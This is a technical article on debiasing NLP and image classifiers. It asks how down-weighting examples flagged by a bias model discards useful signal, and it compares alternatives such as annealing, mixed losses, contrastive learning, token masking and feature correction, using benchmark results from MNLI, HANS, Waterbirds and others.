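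The bias model's share of training compute doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the main model. The bias model that Shen and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter reward model added roughly 8% by parameter count. But developers who train a large model for only one epoch should avoid using a copy of it as the bias model, since scoring alone would then add a third to the training compute.

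## Whether down-weighting throws away useful signal

The second criticism of two-stage debiasing is that down-weighting can throw away useful signal. A weight applies to a whole training example, but the bias model usually flags the example because of one feature. If the example also contains valid features, lowering its weight reduces what the main model learns from those too.

The premise "The committee met every week last spring" and the hypothesis "The committee never met last spring" are correctly labeled a contradiction. A bias model that has learned the negation cue might give that label a probability of 0.95 because of "never", so example reweighting gives the pair a weight of 0.05. But a model can also find the contradiction by comparing "met every week" with "never met". The weight shrinks the pair's whole gradient to a twentieth of its size, so the main model learns less about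 this comparison as well as about the cue.

The main model loses little useful signal if it can learn the same comparison from unflagged pairs, but a lot if it would learn that comparison mainly from pairs like this one.

### Effective sample size

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

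The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ comes from the variance of an average. If the examples give independent and equally noisy measurements, the weighted average of those measurements is as noisy as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ of them.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 0.05 and the other 300 have a weight of 0.9. The weights add up to 305 and their squares to 244.75, so the effective sample size is 305²/244.75, or about 380. Deleting the 700 flagged examples would leave 300, so keeping them at a low weight adds only about 80. Debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ squares the weights, which reduces the effective sample size to about 304.

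The effective sample size can fall much further. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice in effect gives about 260 images 100 times the weight of the other 4,535, which reduces it to roughly 360 images. Yet accuracy on the worst group rose by 14 points, and average accuracy fell by only four.

Effective sample size is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, partly because it treats all examples as equally informative. The main model loses less useful signal than the formula implies if the 700 flagged pairs mostly repeat a few patterns, and more if they include the only examples of some valid inference.

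### Overlapping evidence in a product of experts

In a product of experts, the main model can lose valid signal even if it trains to the optimum, because its logit is then the log-odds of the label given the whole input, minus the bias model's logit. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, the valid evidence alone makes the correct one 95% likely, and the bias model also gives it 95%. If the cue adds nothing to the valid evidence, the correct label is still 95% likely given the whole input, so its odds are 19 to 1. The main model's optimal logit is then $\log 19 - \log 19 = 0$. At test time, without the bias model, it gives each label a probability of 50%, even though the example contains enough valid evidence to classify it.

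This result depends on the overlap between the cue and the valid evidence. If the two were independent given the label, as the method's derivation assumes, their odds would multiply to 361 to 1. The main model would keep odds of 19 to 1 and give the correct label a probability of 95% on its own. A product of experts therefore loses valid signal when the bias model has learned some of it, or when the cue and the valid evidence tend to appear together. In the committee pair, the two overlap because "never" is both the cue and part of what makes the pair a contradiction.

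### Whether the two models use the same words

Down-weighting makes the most sense if the main model would otherwise solve flagged examples in the same way as the bias model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether it does on MNLI and FEVER. They compared a BERT-base with ordinary training to two kinds of bias model, a BERT that received only the hypothesis or claim and a TinyBERT that received the whole input. Each comparison used the validation examples that both models classified correctly.

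For each example, they removed one token at a time and recorded how much the model's logit for the correct label $y$ fell:

$$e_f(x_j) = f(x)_y - f(x \setminus x_j)_y$$

Here $f(x)_y$ is the logit with the whole input and $f(x \setminus x_j)_y$ is the logit without token $x_j$. Each model's token effects form a vector, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar measured the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors. The similarity is 1 if both models depend on the same tokens in the same proportions. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3) have a similarity of 0.

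They then compared this measure with 1,000 human judgements of whether the two models had used similar evidence, 250 for each combination of dataset and bias model. Depending on the combination, an example judged similar had a higher cosine similarity than one judged different 92.5% to 97.4% of the time. They also used these judgements to set a threshold below which they counted the two models as treating an example differently.

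| Dataset | Bias model | Both models correct | Treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis only | 5,381 | 32.0% |
| MNLI | TinyBERT | 6,090 | 32.4% |
| FEVER | Claim only | 12,627 | About a third |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 13,328 | Close to half |

In one MNLI pair, the bias model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked". In a FEVER pair, the bias model relied on "only", and the main model also used the conflict between "film" and "podcast". Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting everything a bias model detects wastes training data.

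The human judgements support this less than the high agreement suggests. Amirkhani and Pilehvar made the judgements themselves by looking at the effects of removing each token. The agreement shows that cosine similarity summarises those effects well, but it doesn't show that the effects reveal how a model reaches its answer. Word overlap is a particular problem because it involves many tokens, so removing one may change little. The percentages also include examples that the bias model got right with low confidence, which lose much less weight than the high-confidence ones.

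Amirkhani and Pilehvar caution that a main model that treats an example differently from the bias model isn't necessarily unbiased, because it may be using another cue. Their breakdown by label makes this plausible. The two models were most likely to differ when the evidence supported the hypothesis or claim, both with the hypothesis-only model on MNLI and with both bias models on FEVER. On MNLI, some of the apparent extra reasoning could be ordinary BERT's reliance on word overlap, which a hypothesis-only model can't detect. When the label was contradiction, the main model mostly relied on the same cues as the bias model, so the "never worked" pair isn't typical.

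An ordinary model's behavior also doesn't directly show which examples are useful for debiased training. The main model in this study had trained on every example at full weight. If it uses valid evidence on a flagged pair, it may have learned to do so from other pairs, in which case down-weighting this one would lose little useful signal. If it relies on the cue instead, the pair may still contain valid evidence that a debiased model could learn from.

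A better test would be to train debiased models with these examples restored to full weight and compare them with models trained with the same number of randomly chosen flagged examples restored. Amirkhani and Pilehvar didn't train any debiased models, so their results don't measure any loss from down-weighting. The results do show that a bias model's correct answer is weak evidence about how the main model solves an example.

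### Several biases at once

A method that covers more biases flags more of the training data. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) measured this for question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage. The researchers trained four bias models. One received only the question word (such as "when"), one received only the sentence most similar to the question, one received no question, and one was a very simple network. The table gives the percentage of training examples these models answered correctly.

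| Dataset | Most similar sentence | At least one model | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.9 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 41.6 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 11.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 51.0 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

On four of the five datasets, lowering the weight of every example that any of the models can answer would affect most of the training data. Wu and colleagues argue that this considerably weakens the training signal.

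Their clearest example of a loss comes from confidence regularization with only the similar-sentence bias model. It lowered the main model's share of exactly correct answers on ordinary data (Natural Questions) from 63.7% to 58.3%, while raising its average over six other datasets by just 0.3 points.

The same experiments suggest that the softened labels caused much of this loss. A version that used the same bias model to down-weight examples, without softening their labels, still beat ordinary training by about 0.6 points on Natural Questions. Softening may be especially harmful in this task because a flattened target spreads its probability over the hundreds of positions in a passage, compared with only three labels in natural language inference.

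Wu and colleagues' method lowers an example's weight only if all four bias models answer it correctly, and lowers it less when the biases are common in the dataset. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points on Natural Questions and by an average of 1.7 points on the other datasets. However, the main model also learned from a teacher's predictions. Replacing those predictions with plain labels lowered the average on the other datasets by 1.95 points, more than the entire gain. The result on those datasets is therefore better evidence for using a teacher than for limiting the down-weighting.

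### Images that barely contribute

In image datasets built to be strongly biased, bias-aligned images make up 95% or more of the training data, and down-weighting reduces the influence of almost all of them. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) weight each image by $1/p_b$, up to a maximum $\gamma$. They report that with fixed weights, most of the main model's updates are tiny ones from bias-aligned images, and that the model struggles to learn useful information from these images, trains slowly, and sometimes ends up less accurate than it could be.

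In an experiment on coloured digits, 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting. Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was highest when the maximum weight was 200, close to the ratio of aligned to conflicting images in the training data. If every aligned image had a weight of 1 and every conflicting image a weight of 200, 1,000 training images would have an effective sample size of only about 20. Accuracy on bias-aligned test images fell steadily as the maximum weight rose, but up to a point the gain on bias-conflicting images was worth that loss.

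A training procedure can also sample images with different probabilities instead of weighting their losses. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, sample each image with probability proportional to the size of its gradient in the bias model. Bias-aligned images produce small gradients, so they seldom appear.

Suppose 1% of 50,000 images are bias-conflicting, and a procedure draws bias-conflicting and bias-aligned images equally often. In one pass of 50,000 draws, each bias-conflicting image appears about 50 times on average, while each bias-aligned image appears about once every two passes. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work which found that oversampling alone fails because the oversampled images aren't diverse enough, so they also randomly rotate images and change their colours.

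Weighting the loss and changing the sampling probabilities are equivalent in expectation. Yet when Do and colleagues compared the two using known bias labels, weighting the loss was more accurate on all three of their datasets. They think this is because weighting keeps the training data diverse. If so, even images with very small weights contribute useful signal. But sampling may also do worse because the network memorises the few images it sees repeatedly.

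### Weights that fade during training

Down-weighting can't discard much signal if the weights stop affecting the network's predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, networks trained with most of these weightings were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

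By then, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an average test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which makes agreement more likely. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases.

Earlier theoretical work on linear classifiers offers an explanation. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. That boundary depends only on where the training points lie, so halving a point's weight doesn't change it, although deleting the point can. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in deep networks.

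A flagged example with a weight of 0.05 may therefore influence a network about as much as any other, if training lasts long enough for the network to fit everything. The main model then loses no valid signal from the example, but it also learns the cue. This can't fully explain how debiased BERT models behave, because they usually train for only a few epochs and do improve on HANS. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. They weighted whole classes rather than individual examples, so it's uncertain how quickly the effect of a bias model's weights would fade.

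Deleting examples has a more lasting effect than down-weighting them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared reweighting groups with deleting examples until the groups were equally large. As networks grew, worst-group error rose with reweighting and fell with deletion. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting, though their average error was almost the same.

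### Training on a small part of the data

Some of the best worst-group results come from models trained on less than half of the available data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly deleted examples until every group was as small as the smallest one. They compared this with sampling batches that contain all groups equally, and with group DRO. All three methods need group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and the share of data kept is calculated from the group sizes.

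| Dataset | Data kept after deletion | Ordinary | Balanced batches | Deletion | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

On average, deletion did slightly better than balanced batches (78.8% against 78.4%), so most of the deleted examples weren't needed for worst-group accuracy. Missing data can't explain most of group DRO's nine-point lead over deletion on MNLI, because balanced batches use all the data and still trail group DRO by more than eight points.

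In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026), Fazla and Hashemi report good results from small subsets chosen without group labels. They first train a bias model that increasingly favours the examples that are easiest for it, then train a second model with it in what amounts to a product of experts. They use the bias model's losses to identify images on which the cue doesn't work, and put these in the subset first. They fill the remaining places with images that follow the cue, chosen to cover a range of difficulty as measured by the second model. Finally, they train a new network on the subset with the ordinary loss.

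The table compares this subset with all the data, a random 10%, and the 10% with the highest scores on EL2N, a standard measure of how hard an example is for a model. MetaShift and UrbanCars are two more image datasets with spurious correlations. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
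| Waterbirds | 81.2 / 98.0 | 62.2 / 96.7 | 88.1 / 89.5 | 91.9 / 92.8 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 / 76.0 | 1.8 / 24.8 | 52.7 / 76.6 | 83.4 / 91.8 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 / 87.3 | 66.0 / 81.8 | 35.2 / 59.6 | 79.4 / 85.0 |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 / 83.3 | 51.1 / 76.1 | 28.5 / 56.6 | 84.3 / 86.9 |

The selected 10% gave better worst-group accuracy than the full data on all four datasets. This is strong evidence that a main model does not need every flagged example. On coloured digits, only 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, so at least 95% of the selected images still follow the cue. A sample of flagged examples was enough there, but a random sample was useless.

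The figure of 10% applies only to the last network, since both models used for selection train on the full data. Training on the smaller dataset also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by five points, whereas a network that used all the data with balanced groups reached 90.0% on the worst group and kept an average of 98.2%.

Training on only the hardest 10% of examples is close to giving flagged examples a weight of zero. This worked fairly well on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift and UrbanCars it had far lower worst-group and average accuracy than training on a random 10%. The hardest examples in those two datasets were evidently not enough to learn the task from, so the choice of which easy examples to keep can matter a lot.

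### When discarding hurts

Down-weighting seems to do most damage when the bias is weak or affects few examples. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure the bias of a feature $a$ by how much its presence changes the distribution of labels $y$. The prevalence of bias is then the share of examples that contain a feature whose bias exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a:\, \rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

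The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. With a KL threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in the usual image benchmarks but only 0.08 in COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. The negation cue is similarly rare in MNLI, where only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the four usual negation words.

Kuang and colleagues call an example "bias-neutral" if it has no biased feature. When most examples are neutral, the bias model learns the task from them and gets them right, so Learning from Failure gives them low weights even though they contain plenty of valid features. The table shows the effect on average accuracy on balanced test data, in per cent, with ordinary training first in each cell and Learning from Failure second.

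| Bias in the training data | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, in nearly all images | 53.4 / 64.6 | 35.4 / 39.0 |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8 / 63.3 | 65.1 / 54.1 |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7 / 69.7 | 64.3 / 55.4 |
| None | 94.1 / 70.2 | 67.9 / 52.0 |

The last row is the most direct measurement of lost signal, because there is no bias for the method to remove. The main model loses 24 points of accuracy on digits and 16 on photographs. On digits, low weights on useful examples seem to be the main cause, because accuracy recovered to 93.2% when Kuang and colleagues scrambled the bias model's images to keep that model from easily learning the digit shapes. On photographs, the same change recovered only about a third of the loss.

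Other ways of setting the weights may do less harm. On a version of CelebA with 5% bias-conflicting images, Do and colleagues got 80.2% with Learning from Failure, 86.4% with ordinary training and 87.4% with their own weights.

Deleting examples can also hurt if it doesn't break the link between the cue and the label. Idrissi and colleagues tried two ways of balancing the labels in CivilComments without using the groups. Deleting 87% of the non-toxic comments gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary training. Sampling the two labels equally often without deleting anything gave 67.5%. Both methods balanced the labels, so the 16-point difference must come from the deleted comments.

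The risk is also high when a valid feature appears mainly in flagged examples, as in the committee pair. Of the 14,671 MNLI training pairs with a negation word, 11,158 are contradictions. At a weight of 0.05, those contradictions count for no more than 558 full-weight pairs, while the other 3,513 pairs keep most of their influence. The main model could still learn other kinds of contradiction from the 57,498 contradictions without a negation word. But it would have much less chance to learn that "never" sometimes makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, and it might even treat the word as evidence against contradiction.

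## Ways to keep the useful signal in flagged examples

A developer can recover some of the signal in flagged examples by down-weighting them less. This takes only a small change to an existing method, but it exposes the main model to more of the biased cue as well as more of the valid features. Other methods keep the flagged examples at full weight and try to stop the main model from relying on the cue.

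### Annealing the bias model's probabilities

Utama and colleagues expected their automatic bias model to pick up several biases and so flag more examples than a model built for one cue. To compensate, they weaken its influence as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace its probability $p_{b,j}$ for each label $j$ with

$$p'_{b,j} = \frac{p_{b,j}^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_{k} p_{b,k}^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}$$

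The exponent $\alpha_t$ falls linearly from 1 at the start to a chosen minimum $a$ at the end. A lower exponent flattens the probabilities.

Suppose the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. With an exponent of 0.8, these become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, so under the $1 - p_b$ rule the example's weight rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. The weight reaches that value only at the last step, and is 0.13 halfway through training. If $a$ is 0, every label ends up with a probability of one third, so all examples end up with the same weight, as in ordinary training.

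In a product of experts, the exponent $\alpha$ multiplies the bias model's logit, as the multiplier $g(x)$ does in the learned-mixin of Clark and colleagues, except that $\alpha$ follows a fixed schedule. With two labels, the main model's optimal logit is the log-odds given the whole input minus $\alpha$ times the bias model's logit. If the whole input and the bias model both put the odds at 19 to 1 in favor of the correct label, the main model gives that label 64% with $\alpha = 0.8$, instead of 50% with $\alpha = 1$. Annealing gives the same 64% whether the example contains valid evidence that the bias model has also learned or only the cue.

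Utama and colleagues set $a$ to 0.8 for all three of their tasks. With a product of experts, annealing raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. On Quora Question Pairs, it raised the F1 score for duplicates from 77.4 to 80.7, but it lowered the score for PAWS non-duplicates from 69.4 to 59.8. The average gain on the four other inference datasets stayed at 1.1 points.

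Utama and colleagues also tried lower values of $a$ with example reweighting on Quora Question Pairs. Scores on PAWS fell as $a$ fell, and with $a = 0$ they returned to the level of ordinary training, even though the exponent is still above 0.5 for the first half of training. The main model evidently learned the cue late, after it had trained on examples with quite unequal weights. They recommend keeping $a$ at 0.6 or 0.8.

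### Adding the ordinary loss back

Sanh and colleagues add a share of the ordinary loss to the product-of-experts loss and keep that share fixed throughout training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p_y - 0.3\,\log p_y$$

Here $\hat p_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label and $p_y$ is the main model's own. In the two-class example, with a bias logit of 3 or −3 and a main model that gives each class a probability of 0.5, the product of experts gives an example the bias model gets confidently wrong 20 times the gradient of one it gets confidently right. The mixed loss adds 0.15 to both gradients, which reduces the ratio to about 5.6. Annealing with an exponent of 0.8 reduces the ratio only from 20 to 11.

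The two remedies differ most on examples that are very easy for the bias model. If the bias logit is 10, annealing to 0.8 only lowers it to 8, so the example still has almost no gradient. The mixed loss always preserves at least 30% of the example's ordinary gradient.

The table compares both remedies with the plain product of experts. Accuracies are percentages, and the HANS columns separate the pairs that follow the overlap rule from those that break it.

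| Source | Training | MNLI | HANS, rule followed | HANS, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.3 | 24.6 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 80.7 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Utama and colleagues | With annealing | 81.9 | 88.4 | 47.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
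| Sanh and colleagues | With ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

The mixed loss raised accuracy by two points on MNLI but lowered it by 15 points on the HANS pairs that break the rule. This drop barely shows in the overall HANS score, which fell by less than one point because accuracy on the other half of the pairs rose by 13.

Annealing lowered the score on the rule-breaking HANS pairs by 6.7 points for each point gained on MNLI, and the mixed loss lowered it by 7.6. Returning fully to ordinary training would lower it by 8.1 and 9.4 points respectively for each point gained. Both remedies therefore do little better than a compromise between ordinary and debiased training, and their small advantage could be due to chance, since scores on those pairs have standard deviations of six to eight points.

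The gain on MNLI doesn't show that the main model has recovered valid features either, because using the cue also raises accuracy on the ordinary test set. Results on the hard MNLI examples, where cues in the hypothesis don't help, are a little more informative. The model trained with the mixed loss scored 77.6% on these, about a point above the product of experts and slightly above ordinary training. So some of what it recovered wasn't a cue in the hypothesis, though it could have been word overlap.

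Reading comprehension results are better evidence that a product of experts can discard useful information. On SQuAD, the mixed loss raised the F1 score from 83.1 to 86.5. It also scored 56.8 and 61.0 on the two sets of passages with misleading sentences, about two to three points higher than both the plain product of experts and ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the bias model learned more useful information on this task, and that removing all of it was a mistake.

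The weight of the ordinary loss also affected the balance less on SQuAD. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.9 gained 2.7 points on ordinary passages and lost 1.6 on the first misleading set. How much a developer should soften the down-weighting seems to depend on what the bias model has learned, which is hard to know without a challenge set.

### Contrastive learning

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, argue that down-weighting leaves the cue in the main model's representations and changes only how the model uses it. In their view, this is why accuracy on ordinary data falls. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning, changes the representations directly. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar representations to examples that belong together and different ones to examples that don't. The method works as follows:

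1. Train TinyBERT on the whole dataset as the bias model, and save a copy after every epoch.
2. Collect the training examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. In these, the cue probably points the wrong way.
3. For each training example, choose 150 partners from this collection that are as unlike it as possible, and pull their representations towards its own.
4. Find the example with a different label that is closest to it in the bias model's representation, and push that example away. Repeat the search with the saved copy for each epoch, because the strength of different cues changes during training.

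For an entailment whose two sentences share most of their words, a suitable partner would be an entailment like the one about inconsistencies in a book, where "nothing" misled TinyBERT into predicting contradiction. The example to push away would be a non-entailment whose sentences also share most of their words. Overlap can't separate this pair from the original, so the main model has to represent some other difference between them.

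For example $i$, with partners $P_i$ and examples to push away $N_i$, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h'_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N_i}\exp(h_i \cdot h'_k/\tau)}$$

where $h_i$ is the main model's representation of the example, and $h'$ comes from a slowly changing copy of the main model. The set $N_i$ also includes other examples from a queue of stored representations. Lyu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.04, which makes the loss very sensitive to similarity. A difference of 0.1 between two dot products changes the corresponding terms by a factor of 12.

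The total loss is 90% ordinary cross-entropy and 10% contrastive loss. Flagged examples keep their full weight in the cross-entropy, so the main model can still learn from their valid features. The examples collected in step 2 seem to get some extra weight, because Lyu and colleagues add them to the training set again to provide enough pairs.

The table compares the method with ordinary training and three older methods. All the debiasing methods used the same bias model. The first three columns give percentage accuracy, and the last shows how easily a probe can extract word overlap from the main model's representations on MNLI.

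| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 3.29 |
| Reweighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 3.68 |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | 67.3 | 82.2 | 3.68 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2 | 64.9 | 85.3 | 4.34 |
| Contrastive method | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 2.79 |

The contrastive method gained seven points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI or FEVER. On the two versions of FEVER's symmetric set, it gained 6.7 and 4.6 points. It was also the only method that made the cue harder to extract from the model's representations, although a probe still detected overlap 85% of the time, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

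About two of the seven points gained on HANS come from contrastive learning in general. With randomly chosen partners and no special examples to push away, the method scored 63.2%. Deliberately choosing just the partners, or just the examples to push away, raised the score to about 66%, so both choices contribute.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. HANS accuracy ranged from 64.9% to 68.3% as the threshold in step 2 varied between 0.4 and 0.8. Lyu and colleagues used the values with the best HANS scores for this threshold, the number of partners, and the number of examples to push away, so the result probably benefits from tuning on the challenge set. They also report only the overall HANS score, which can hide large changes in the two halves, as with the mixed loss.

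The bias model takes little compute. The slowly changing copy needs a forward pass for every example, which adds about a third to the main model's training compute by the rule of thumb used earlier. The repeated searches add more.

### Masking the words that carry the cue

Divergence-based regularization, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in *DBR*, hides particular words instead of lowering the weight of the whole example. (The noise that Ghaddar and colleagues add to attended tokens is a milder form of the same idea.) It has more stages than the methods above:

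1. Train an ordinary BERT on the whole dataset for 12 epochs.
2. For each example, estimate how much each token contributes to this model's probability for the correct label, and select the top three.
3. Train a small bias model to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask the tokens.
4. Train the main model on the original examples, and penalise it when its predictions differ between the original and the masked version.

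Step 2 uses integrated gradients. The method replaces the word vectors $x$ with zeros $x_0$, moves back to the real input in $m$ small steps, and averages the gradients of the correct label's probability $f_y$ along the way:

$$g(x) = (x - x_0)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x f_y\!\left(x_0 + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x_0)\right)$$

A token's score is the length of its part of $g(x)$, so a token that counts against the correct label can score as high as one that supports it.

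In step 3, the method measures confidence by the variance of the bias model's probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.24, and the maximum for three labels is 0.33. The method rescales the variances within each batch to run from 0 to 1 and uses the results as masking probabilities. It therefore always masks the most confident example in a batch and never masks the least confident one, even if the data contain no bias.

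The loss in step 4 is the ordinary cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for MNLI. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original example but gives all three labels equal probability on the masked one, the penalty is about 0.28, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.11. Training therefore strongly pushes the main model to become less confident or to find the answer in the remaining words. If its prediction is the same with and without the three tokens, the penalty is zero.

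Masking the cue keeps valid features that lie in other words. It doesn't help with the pair about the committee that "never met", because without "never" the second sentence no longer contradicts the first. Li and colleagues mask at random, with a probability that depends on the bias model's confidence, because masking can destroy an example's meaning. This scored 84.5% on MNLI and 68.6% on HANS, compared with 83.9% and 67.4% for masking the selected tokens in every example.

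On the hard MNLI examples, the method scored 78.8%, nearly two points above ordinary training. On PAWS, it raised accuracy from 33.5% to 41.8% and lost only 0.3 points on ordinary Quora pairs. Reweighting gained far more on PAWS but lost almost six points on Quora. Masking three words may not be enough to hide the cue, which is that the two questions share nearly all their words.

The claim that the method loses nothing on MNLI needs a correction. Li and colleagues tested their model on the "mismatched" MNLI set, which contains kinds of text absent from the training data, but their 84.5% baseline appears to come from the "matched" set. Sanh and colleagues got 84.9% on the mismatched set with ordinary training, so the method may lose about 0.4 points, which is still very little.

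The bias model reached 97% accuracy on examples from MNLI's training set using three tokens from each, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it is strongly biased. But step 2 uses the correct label to choose those tokens. If the token representations also come from the BERT in step 1, which had trained on the same examples for 12 epochs, they may contain memorised labels, and the masking probabilities would then have little to do with shortcuts.

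Divergence-based regularization addresses the loss of signal from down-weighting, but not the extra compute. It trains a full-size model on all the data before training the main model, which processes both the original and a masked version of each example. This takes roughly three times as much compute as one ordinary run of the same length, not counting the many gradients that step 2 needs.

### Correcting the features of an ordinary model

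Some recent methods don't use a separate weak model. They take a network trained in the ordinary way, freeze its feature layers, and change only how the features are used. Those layers were trained with every example at full weight.

In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for individual neurons that contribute to a network's wrong predictions. They run the network on held-out data with class labels and, within each class, compare each neuron's median activation on misclassified and correctly classified examples. If a neuron's median is 0.8 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones, it probably responds to something other than the bird. The method sets the activations of such neurons to zero and retrains the last layer on class-balanced training data.

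Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 92.2% without group labels, even for choosing the settings. But the neurons have to be found with held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data instead, worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 42.0%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training. The network had probably memorised those examples, so its errors on them were too few to be informative.

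Zeroing a neuron can also remove valid signal because most neurons respond to a mixture of features, as Zheng and colleagues accept. On CelebA, setting the selected neurons to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 71.5% for reducing them to 20% of their activation. However, average accuracy was 3.5 points lower with the neurons at zero. Partial reduction presumably does worse on the worst group because the retrained layer can undo it by giving those neurons larger weights.

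In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the positions of examples in feature space. If the background dominates the features, a waterbird on land lies closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. The method splits each class into examples nearest to their own class average and examples nearer to another class's average. It then estimates what the class would look like without the bias by taking the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

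Suppose a feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and 95 of 100 waterbirds appear on water. The feature's average over all the waterbirds is 0.9, while the midpoint between the group on water and the group on land is 0. The method learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards the midpoint of their class, which shrinks the background feature and leaves the bird's features mostly intact. It then trains a new classifier on equal numbers of examples from both groups.

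This takes a few seconds on Waterbirds and about 16 seconds on MNLI, once the ordinary network is trained and its features are stored. It needs validation data with class labels but no group labels. The method reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But the split works only if the spurious feature is strong enough to pull the exceptions towards the wrong class, and *Let Samples Speak* acknowledges that the method may not suit weaker biases. A mislabelled example would also lie near the wrong class average, so the method could mistake it for an exception, much as a bias model does.

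On MNLI, both methods are about as accurate as Just Train Twice on the worst group and more accurate on average. Just Train Twice reached 72.6% on the worst group and 78.6% on average. Zheng and colleagues report 72.1% and 81.1%, and *Let Samples Speak* reports 73.1% and 80.4%. Ordinary training averages about 82%, so correcting the features avoids roughly half or more of the drop in average accuracy that comes from upweighting the first model's errors.
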